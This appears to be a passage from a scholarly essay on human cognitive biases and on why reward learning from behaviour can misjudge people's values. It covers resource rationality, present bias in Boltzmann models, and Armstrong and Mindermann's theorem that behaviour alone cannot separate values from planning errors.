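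Gary Marcus doubts that biases need a purpose. In *Kluge* (2008), named after an engineer's word for a clumsy fix, he argued that the mind is a patchwork because evolution modifies whatever already exists and keeps what works well enough. Ernest Davis and Marcus continued the argument in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, using failures of memory as examples. Parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord, and people who recognise hundreds of faces from school forget where they parked three hours ago. Davis and Marcus argued that ordinary forgetfulness cannot be a fixed limit of the brain, because memory tricks can greatly improve recall.

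Lieder and Griffiths agree that the brain's capacity alone does not explain these failures. They suggest that memory may be better suited to the problems our ancestors faced, such as finding their way and dealing with other people, than to remembering ten-digit numbers. They add that even a good general-purpose mechanism will fail in some cases, so a list of failures cannot show that the mechanism is bad. The logic is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can measure how often our ancestors needed each kind of memory.

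### The cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths defend a more exact version of Simon's idea, which they call resource rationality. A person should use the mental procedure h that maximises

E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of using h]

Thinking about a decision takes time and attention that the person could have used for something else. Nobody calculates this trade-off before each decision, because that would be harder than the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that people use procedures they have already acquired through evolution, childhood development and practice, and that these procedures are good ones for most situations.

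Anchoring shows how an efficient procedure can produce a bias. Suppose someone starts from an anchor 40 units from the truth and adjusts in steps, each halving the remaining error. Each unit of error carries a penalty of 1, and each step carries a penalty for the effort it takes. The table shows the total penalty.

| Steps taken | Error left | Total cost at 3 per step | Total cost at 6 per step |
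|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | **22** |
| 3 | 5 | **14** | 23 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 26.5 |

If each step carries a penalty of 3 and each unit of error a penalty of 1, it is best to stop after three steps, 5 units from the truth, because a fourth step would remove only 2.5 units of error. If time pressure raises the penalty per step to 6, it is best to stop after two steps, 10 units from the truth. The remaining error is always on the anchor's side. If the truth is 100, someone who starts at 60 stops at 95, and someone who starts at 140 stops at 105. Under time pressure, they stop at 90 and 110. If accuracy matters more, so that each unit of error carries a penalty of 2 and each step a penalty of 3, a fourth step is worth taking and the error falls to 2.5.

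Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested both predictions in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had generated the anchor themselves or been given it. The step-by-step process is more doubtful, because Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people move steadily away from an anchor in one direction. That result counts against the halving in the table more than against Lieder and Griffiths's full model, in which the mind tries out random adjustments and keeps or rejects each one. Neither version explains why people would start from a useless number, as the students did when they priced a keyboard after writing down their social security digits.

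The same principle can explain choices that look careless. Suppose one of two buttons pays out on each round, the left one 70% of the time. Someone who always presses left wins 70% of the rounds. People tend instead to press left about 70% of the time, which wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 that people would choose this way if they imagined a single outcome before each press and acted on it. They calculated that imagining just one outcome is best if pressing takes no more than three times as long as imagining, because the time saved allows more rounds. Further thought is worthwhile when more money is at stake, and experiments have found that people then move closer to always pressing the better button.

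Researchers can also use the theory to measure how far people fall short of the optimum. In planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, though only about 55% of their steps matched the optimal strategy. People sometimes think too much. In simple tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than is optimal.

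### Risk aversion from imprecise numbers

Someone who maximises expected utility should accept nearly any small bet with a positive average payoff, because winning or losing a few dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth. Many people refuse such bets. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) attribute this to how the brain represents quantities.

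In their model, the mind registers an amount of money with a random error proportional to its size, much as the eye judges the number of dots on a screen. Because this reading is unreliable, the best estimate combines it with what amounts are usually like, which pulls every estimate towards a typical value. If the reading has weight s and the typical value has weight 1 − s, a true ratio of k between two amounts looks on average like a ratio of k^s. Suppose s = 0.8 and someone chooses between $10 for sure and a 50% chance of $20. The prize is twice the sure amount but seems only 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as large, so the gamble seems worth 87% of the sure payment. The prize would have to be 10 × 2^(1/0.8), or about $23.80, for the two options to seem equally good.

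Correcting for the random errors always shrinks the gap in the same direction, so mental noise biases behaviour. According to the model, multiplying all the payments by ten should not change people's choices, and Khaw and colleagues found that choices did depend mainly on the ratio between the amounts. The model also predicts that people with less precise representations will be more erratic and more cautious.

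This simple version cannot explain everyone's choices. Consider a coin toss that wins $10 or loses $12. Pulling both amounts towards the same typical amount makes the bet look closer to fair but never favourable, yet most people in one American sample accepted it. Lieder and Griffiths also cite Beck and colleagues, who argue that the noise neuroscientists have measured in the brain is too small to explain how variable and inaccurate people are. Beck and colleagues think the brain relies on approximate calculations, which have biases of their own.

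### Can a cost explain any bias?

The most serious objection to resource rationality is that a theorist can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. In the anchoring example, if a person stops 10 units off, the theorist can make that the best place to stop by setting the cost of each step between 5 and 10. If the person stops 20 units off, a cost between 10 and 20 does the same, and if they never adjust, a cost above 20 explains that too. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs warned that the theory doesn't restrict what can count as a limit, which invites "just-so" stories. They would allow only one kind of constraint, on how much information a mental channel can carry.

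Lieder and Griffiths answer that time pressure and a small working memory are different, so models need more than one kind of constraint. They instead ask researchers to measure the assumed constraints independently, or to use the fitted model to predict something it was not designed to explain. They concede that researchers often have to estimate the constraints from the behaviour being explained, which makes the models hard to refute in practice.

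By that standard, the theory does fairly well on anchoring, since the experimenters raised the cost of time themselves and predicted the effect. Other cases are weaker. Davis and Marcus point out that two studies offered as rational explanations of confirmation bias define it narrowly, as testing what one's own theory predicts. The term usually also covers ignoring and forgetting contrary evidence, which those studies do not justify.

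### Are biases mistakes?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) looked at who gives the textbook answer on reasoning tasks. They found that students with higher college-entrance scores gave it more often on many tasks, and that people who did well on one task tended to do well on others. If psychologists had been using the wrong standard, the best reasoners would have no particular reason to agree with it. If the errors were momentary lapses, failing one problem would not make a person more likely to fail another. Both findings count against the view that every bias is a sensible adaptation that psychologists have misunderstood.

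The finding that more able people show fewer biases is less damaging to resource rationality. If each step of thought takes an able student 3 units of effort and another student 6, the first will end up closer to the truth even though both are using their minds as well as they can. The pattern also has exceptions. Stanovich and West (2008) later found that several biases, including anchoring, were almost unrelated to ability. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high scores, so it would count as a good answer if agreement among able people were the test.

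The evidence supports the idea that some biases come from contingent limits of the mind. Anchoring shrinks when accuracy is worth more, and people make fewer errors about medical tests when the numbers are given as counts. But preference reversals persisted despite real payments and careful instructions. A bias that comes from a limit can still be an error. A doctor who tells a woman with a 7.8% chance of cancer that she probably has it is wrong, whatever the reason for the mistake. Lieder and Griffiths propose redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality. Under that definition, an estimate of 95 for a true value of 100 might not count as biased, but it would still be 5 too low, and a system that took it at face value would also be off by 5.

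An adaptation can work against the person who has it. Stanovich and West distinguish what helped our ancestors' genes spread from what helps a person get what they want now. A system that learns human values is meant to learn the latter, so evidence that a bias was once useful is not enough reason to leave it uncorrected.

### Reading a biased choice

Each explanation leads to a different interpretation of the same behaviour. If people satisfice, a choice shows that the option was good enough, but not how it compares with options they never examined. Suppose someone who will accept any flat worth at least 80 to them takes one worth 82. A learner should not conclude that they prefer it to an unseen flat worth 95. The learner needs to know which options the person examined as well as which one they chose. If people answer an easier question in place of the one they face, the learner has to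 work out which easier question they answered. For example, someone might judge the danger of flying by how easily plane crashes come to mind, and drive instead. The learner should not take this choice as evidence that they love driving.

The best advice from ecological rationality is for the people who collect the data. They can ask questions in a form that people handle well, which leaves fewer errors to correct, and they should check their own standard before they call an answer wrong. On the error-management account, a walker's jump away from a possible snake is evidence that a snakebite would be very bad, but poor evidence that the walker thinks snakes are common. If Marcus is right, designers cannot derive corrections from a general principle and will have to measure each bias separately.

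Under resource rationality, the time and effort people put into a choice are part of the evidence about what they value. Slow choices with a lot at stake deserve more weight than quick, trivial ones. The theory can also be used to calculate how much to correct for a bias. In the anchoring example, a person who has made at least one adjustment always stops with an error between one and two times the cost of a step. A learner that knew this cost, and whether the anchor was too high or too low, could correct the estimate fairly well without knowing where the person began.

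The reason a person avoids risk can change what a system ought to do on their behalf. Suppose someone turns down a 50% chance of $22 in favour of $10 for sure. If they dislike risk, an assistant that manages their money should turn down such bets too. If they want the money but have an imprecise sense of the amounts, the assistant should accept, because it can do the arithmetic exactly. A single refusal is consistent with both explanations. Offering the same bet repeatedly would help a little to distinguish them, because if imprecision is the cause, the most cautious people should also be the least consistent.

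## What goes wrong when biased choices are read as nearly optimal

A learner that treats every departure from optimal choice as random noise can badly misjudge what a person with present bias values.

Suppose a gym session takes time and effort worth 6 to the person today and brings a benefit of 8 later, so it is worth 2 overall. With a present-bias factor b of 0.7, it feels worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 when the person decides on the day. If staying at home is worth 0 and β = 1, the person goes with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or about 40%.

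A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and ignores present bias would infer from the 40% rate that exercise has a value of −0.4, leaving this person slightly worse off. (Without the bias, the person would go 88% of the time.) An assistant that planned the week to maximise the inferred reward would never schedule a session. Copying the person's flawed choices would give them an average benefit of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 a day, while the assistant's plan would give them none.

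A b of 0.7 is lower than most experiments find, but it is plausible. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) reports an estimate of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11, from data on household saving and credit card debt.

### Why more data does not help

A longer record of the same choices makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the learner compares the hypothesis that exercise is worth 2 with the hypothesis that it is worth −0.4. Each visit to the gym multiplies the odds in favour of 2 by 0.88/0.40, or about 2.2. Each day at home divides them by 0.60/0.12, or about 5. After ten typical days, four at the gym and six at home, a learner that started with even odds favours −0.4 by about 700 to 1.

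The same thing happens if the learner considers every possible value. After 100 days its estimate is −0.4, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 0. After 10,000 days the interval runs from −0.44 to −0.36.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that, under certain conditions, Bayesian learning settles on the hypothesis closest to the process that produced the data, even when no hypothesis in the model matches that process. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much less log probability the hypothesis gives to the data than the true process does, on average per observation. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved related results for models whose log-likelihood is concave, including the two-option Boltzmann formula. In both cases, closeness depends only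 on the probabilities a hypothesis gives to the observed choices, not on how accurately it describes what the person values.

In the gym example, an unbiased person who valued exercise at −0.4 would also go 40% of the time, so checking the learner's predictions against more same-day choices would never reveal the mistake.

### Choices made in advance

The mistake can show up when the person decides at a different time. If they commit to a session a week ahead, b multiplies the cost as well as the benefit. The session then feels worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, and the person signs up 80% of the time. Real choices shift similarly. Laibson describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate for the same day.

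A learner that ignores present bias has to fit a single value to both sets of choices. With equal numbers of each, its best estimate is 0.41, which wrongly predicts a 60% rate for both. If nine in ten of the observations are same-day choices, the estimate falls to −0.24. Exercise can therefore appear good or bad for this person depending on how the observer happened to collect the data.

A learner that includes b in its model can do better. But from same-day choices alone, it can infer only that b × benefit = 5.6, so every row of this table fits those choices equally well.

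| b | Benefit | Value after cost | Goes when deciding today | Signs up a week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | −0.4 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 40% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.56 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 90% |

The 80% rate for advance choices means b × (benefit − 6) = 1.4. Since b × benefit = 5.6, b is 0.7 and the benefit is 8.

The solution requires the learner to already know the cost and β. If β were 2, the same two percentages would imply a b of 0.85 and a benefit of 6.8, and if β were 0.5, they would imply 0.4 and 13. The learner must also count present bias as a mistake, but someone who thinks today's comfort deserves extra weight could agree that their b is 0.7 and still say they were right to stay at home.

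Gym contracts provide similar evidence outside the laboratory. Laibson cites research by DellaVigna and Malmendier on gym members who paid about $75 a month and went about four times, or $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 a visit. A learner would infer from the contracts alone that these people valued exercise highly, and from the visits alone that they did not. The contracts are biased evidence too, because members may have overestimated how often they would go.

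When one choice leads to another, the resulting behaviour can be hard to explain as optimal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercise, with a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 one step later. With hyperbolic discounting, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A learner that assumes nearly optimal choice must attribute this to chance or to a liking for buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount in this way, even complete knowledge of their policy generally does not determine their reward function precisely enough to identify the best policy for them.

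### What adjusting β can absorb

Lowering β, a simpler remedy that makes the learner expect more errors, does not correct the mistake in the gym example. For any β above 0, the Boltzmann formula implies that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so the learner must conclude that someone who goes 40% of the time prefers to stay at home. The inferred value is −0.4/β, so lowering β to 0.1 would make it −4, even further from the truth.

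A lower β does slow learning if the learner has firm limits on how large a value can be. Suppose it considers only the values 2 and −2. After four visits and six days at home, the odds favour −2 by 55 to 1 when β is 1, but only by 1.5 to 1 when β is 0.1. The learner with the lower β reaches 55 to 1 after 100 days with the same proportion of visits.

Ghosal and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much it helps to fit β to the person. Their simulated people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer how much they valued each colour. To fit β, the learner first watched each person pursue rewards the learner already knew. The researchers compared this learner with one that fixed β at 1 and one that had an exact model of the bias. They measured regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward is as good as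 acting on the true one, and 1 if it is no better than acting at random.

Fitting β reduced regret for simulated people who discounted the future too steeply and for those who attended mainly to the most intense moments of an experience. For simulated people with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. In many of the tests with a single bias, however, the fitted β still did much worse than the exact model.

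Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist changed from one reward function to another, so a value fitted to known rewards did not carry over to unknown ones. When discounting was very steep, the Boltzmann formula could match the behaviour closely, but about equally well with any of the candidate rewards.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If someone picks an option that is worse than the best by 2, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−2β) under the true reward function. This is 14% when β is 1 and 0.005% when β is 5, so a learner that expects near-perfect choices almost rules out the true reward function after one such mistake. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones even when β is too low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement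 Learning* (2026) also reports that a slight underestimate is safer, and that with little data it can work better than the correct value.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. A fitted β helped when participants demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls, but it made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly. A more serious limitation is that the method needs people to pursue a reward the researchers have chosen. Researchers can tell participants to seek out blue tiles, but they can't set how much someone values their health and then observe how often that person exercises.

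Without this calibration, the learner has to estimate β and the reward together. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans simulated such a case in a 2017 essay. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumes that she chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited six days, the learner was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned almost to its starting estimate of what she wanted. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that she did not care.

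More recent methods let β vary. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) makes it depend on the situation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of a task, because someone showing a robot what to do may overlook some features. In the gym example, with equal numbers of same-day and advance choices, lowering β to 0.1 for the same-day choices alone raises the estimate from 0.41 to about 1.3, but the designer has to know which choices to distrust.

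Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability that a bias influenced each rating. They tested the method on simulated ratings, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. With every fixed β they tried, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time. Using these estimates to set β separately for each rating raised this to 67.6%. The improvement depended on how well the judge could recognise the bias. For four kinds of bias where the judge did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by no more than one percentage point.

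### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats each error as independent of the last, but people often repeat their errors. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the learner already knows that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan applied the formula to whole policies instead:

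P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Better policies are more probable at first, but after four days the learner gives more weight to policies that take route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate people in other recordings of the game, even though it adapted to each player using less than three minutes of their moves. The learner was given the reward in all of these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring it to future work. They argue that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour when their goal is known, using it to infer an unknown goal will give the wrong answer.

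In the gym example, this approach would limit the learner's overconfidence. The learner would treat many days at home as evidence of a single habit, so once the habit was clear, further days would add almost no evidence about the value of exercise. The learner would still lean towards thinking that exercise was not worthwhile, because a person is less likely to have a habit of skipping exercise if it is valuable.

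### Missing options, beliefs and plans

A learner can also misread someone who has no bias. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the learner may be wrong about what the person could have done, what they knew or what they were working towards.

Suppose an unbiased person values a gym session at 2 and goes on 88% of the days when the gym is open, but the gym is closed three days a week. A learner that does not know about the closures sees visits on about half of all days and concludes that the person is indifferent to exercise. Lowering β would not help either, because the rate would still suggest indifference.

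Gaps in a person's knowledge cause similar errors. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes that the person knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk. If it assumes that people never forget their passwords, it could infer that someone who keeps resetting theirs enjoys doing so.

People may also be unsure what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of their own rewards that improve with experience. The model assumes that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. A longer record does help here, because the person's later choices are better evidence of what they value, whereas the present bias in the gym example does not fade.

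Long-term plans are harder to infer because a wrong explanation can predict almost all of a person's actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A learner that infers the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily predict fewer. The difference becomes obvious only if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first learner predicts that the person will continue the boring work.

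Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to object that a closer look at how the person works would reveal the goal. But they note that language models based on simple word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reason to think the structure was real.

The available data makes plans even harder to recognise. Internet companies often have short records of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different goals or have reached different stages of the same plan. Even a long record of one person's online activity may include evenings spent reading course notes but leave out the exam and the job that followed.

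Better prediction would not solve every case, because some people predictably do things they do not value, like the smokers who wish to quit. Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict his choices even in many situations that have never occurred. Steinhardt and Evans therefore argue that standard IRL would not recover his true values even from unlimited data on what he would do in other circumstances.

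## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Even with plenty of data, a learner that does not assume nearly optimal choice may be unable to work out what someone like Bob wants. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem", a version of the task with every practical obstacle removed. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought the problem was wide open even in this form.

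The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a more accurate model would not help. A system that relied on it could imitate the person, but to improve on them it would have to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy does not show that. Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

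Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem in the final version of their paper, published in 2018.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy π completely. They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with π if p(R) = π, and prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it is given. Even perfect knowledge of behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

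Suppose someone smokes at home but never at the office, and these are the only two situations. There are four possible policies, since in each place the person either smokes or declines. If we ignore ties and the strength of preferences, there are also four possible reward functions, since in each place one of the two actions is better. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward function, exactly 64 planners assign it the observed policy. An observer who initially treats all planners as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward function from watching the person.

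Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly criticises IRL for treating facts about what people do as standards for what a machine should do.

The theorem also limits how well a system can act on a person's behalf. Regret is the reward a system loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy, there is a reward function under which regret is at least half the largest possible. Since behaviour rules out no reward function, the person's could be that one.

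For example, suppose an assistant must either buy cigarettes or throw them away, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The wrong choice can lose 2 compared with the right one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, half the maximum, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Watching the person cannot guarantee a smaller expected loss, although a real system might do better.

### Why preferring simple explanations fails

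Theorems of this kind are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by assuming that simpler explanations are more probable. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for instance, but a smooth one is usually a better guess than a jagged one. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same assumption would identify a person's values. They measured the simplicity of the planner and reward function together by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of both.

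They found three degenerate pairs, trivial explanations that fit any policy. The table shows them for the person who smokes only at home.

| Planner | Reward for smoking / declining at home | Reward for smoking / declining at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the higher immediate reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
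| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lower immediate reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |

All three pairs produce the observed behaviour. With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing. With the greedy planner, the person wants to do what they do, and never makes a mistake. With the anti-greedy planner, everything they do is a mistake, so a helpful assistant would take away their cigarettes at home and hand them out at the office. Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that this person would rather not smoke anywhere, resists at the office and gives in to a craving at home.

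The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. For example, it can build the greedy pair by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. If all these steps take 200 bits of code, each degenerate pair is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, even if the person's policy takes billions of bits to describe.

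A similar trick works on the sensible explanation. A programmer can reverse the sign of its reward function and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same and the program barely changes in length. Under the reversed explanation, the person in the example wants to smoke everywhere, but at the office they perversely take the action they like less. An assistant that accepted this explanation would supply cigarettes, while one that accepted the original would help the person quit.

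These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair, which would make that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the basic steps are short, but computer scientists have not settled what makes a language reasonable.

The results also allow the explanations to differ slightly in length. Under a common rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, a reversed explanation 10 bits longer would be about 1,000 times less probable. But the learner's conclusion about whether someone wants to smoke would then depend on a few bits that a different language might add or remove.

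### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner (a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions). They also prove that, in a reasonable language, the degenerate planner-reward pairs are close to the simplest that fit the policy, and that a pair is about as simple as its reversal, in which both the planner and the reward function are negated. They conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, preferring simple explanations would lead a learner away from the right answer.

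The first of their three arguments is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about people's mistakes. As well as including anchoring, for example, it has to specify how strongly an anchor affects the price a particular person will pay for chocolate and for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because their planners are always right, always wrong or indifferent.

They also argue that what counts as a mistake depends on who is judging. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to two gambling problems similar to those given to the money managers, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore include information about the judge that is not in the person's policy.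 Finally, they note that thinkers have sought a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

These arguments are suggestive but incomplete. A person's policy is complex too, so the question is whether the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program that produces the policy. If the brain computes values and then plans imperfectly, the shortest program might contain both parts, and the sensible pair could be the simplest, slightly shorter than the degenerate ones. Christiano's description of human decisions makes this less likely. He sees them as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and thinks "reproductive success" is the most likely answer to what the brain is optimising. The long search for a theory is weak evidence, since physicists also took centuries to find simple laws.

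Physics has degenerate explanations too, but they cause a problem for learning values that they do not cause for prediction. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always propose a single law that everything happens exactly as it did. The choice between explanations with the same predictions makes no difference when the aim is to predict events. But a system that learns values discards the planner and maximises the reward function, so explanations that agree about the person's behaviour can lead the system to do opposite things.

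Other researchers now treat the main result as established. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The proved part alone supports that claim, even if the conjecture is false.

### Ambiguity that more environments can reduce

Researchers already knew that IRL cannot determine a reward function exactly. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh described two reasons in 2016. The first, which is harmless, is that doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change which action is best. The second is that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in one environment. Someone who always takes the left-hand road might like the noodle shop at the end of it, or might just like the road. An observer could find out which by watching what they do when the shop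 moves.

An observer can infer a person's values from their behaviour by assuming that the person chooses well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal. The agent must maximise utility perfectly and keep doing so in new environments, and the observer must see everything and be able to design the environments.

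Choices with random errors can be informative too. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar for people who follow the Boltzmann pattern. If the observer knows how actions change the situation and how the person discounts the future, the choices determine the reward function except for an adjustment based on a number attached to each situation. The note also describes a 2022 proof that a reward function learned from people's behaviour can work in new environments, even when some of this ambiguity remains, if the environments in which they were observed differ enough in how they respond to actions.

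The observer may not need to know how reliable the choices are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies players in competitive games who choose better moves more often, and proves conditions under which an observer can recover both their rewards and their rationality parameter. The players' moves must not be completely random, and the observer must know the overall scale of the rewards and everything about the planner except the rationality parameter.

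If nothing is known about the planner, observing a person in new environments does not help separate their values from their biases. If we also watch the smoker at parties, there are now eight policies and eight reward functions, but each reward function still has an equal share of the compatible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so no experiment on behaviour could add information.

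Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for the comparisons used to train language models. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks answer A over answer B is

default tendency + attention × (reward of A − reward of B)

The default tendency covers anything that favours an answer regardless of its merits, such as a confident tone. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, which gives log odds of about 1. If attention is 0.5 and there is no default tendency, A must be better than B by 2, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. But if the default tendency favours A by 2, A must be worse by 2, since 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Any rewards can fit the data given some set of default tendencies, so Xing concludes that neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model can show on its own which rewards are right.

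If default tendencies are all zero, the answer that raters favour in each pair must be the better one. But the comparisons cannot confirm this assumption, and even if it holds, they don't show how much better the favoured answer is.

### Counting the time a computation takes

Perhaps the problem is the definition of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, and the greedy pair seems slow. To choose among 100 actions, the greedy planner computes the reward of each one, which means running the person's policy again each time.

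Armstrong and Mindermann considered two measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent pair does just as well under both, because its planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair can be almost as fast if its planner can read the reward function's code. When the planner recognises code that simply rewards whatever the policy does, it can run the policy once and take that action.

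Other proposals limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. They fail because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For instance, a learner could use the indifferent pair to explain the smoker's behaviour at home and the greedy pair to explain it at the office. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof about running time, and they do not show that every possible measure of complexity fails.

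### Assuming that people are nearly rational

A designer could instead assume that people usually do what is best for them. This excludes the anti-greedy planner and the reversed version of the sensible explanation. But the greedy pair, whose planner never makes a mistake, fits the assumption better than the sensible explanation, which requires the smoker to make a mistake every evening. A learner that looked for the most rational planner would therefore conclude that the person wants to smoke at home.

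Some learning algorithms start by assuming that a person acts near-optimally, then adjust their model of the person's planning to fit the behaviour. They still need something else to keep them from treating every mistake as a preference, such as knowing the person's rewards in some tasks or assuming that the same reward function applies in many situations.

A weaker assumption is that people become nearly rational with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell, considers a person whose average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can do nearly as well as this person by copying their most recent action, but the paper proves that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function. For example, someone who tries everything in a canteen and settles on noodles shows that noodles are their favourite, but not whether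 soup is a close second or something they can barely eat. An observer would need to know this to choose well for them when there are no noodles.

The observer can learn more from someone who settles into the Boltzmann pattern, because that person still orders soup now and then, and how often they do shows how much they like it. But if the smoker never learns to resist the evening cigarette, an observer who expects practice to remove mistakes will conclude that smoking it is not a mistake.

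### Resource rationality as a prior

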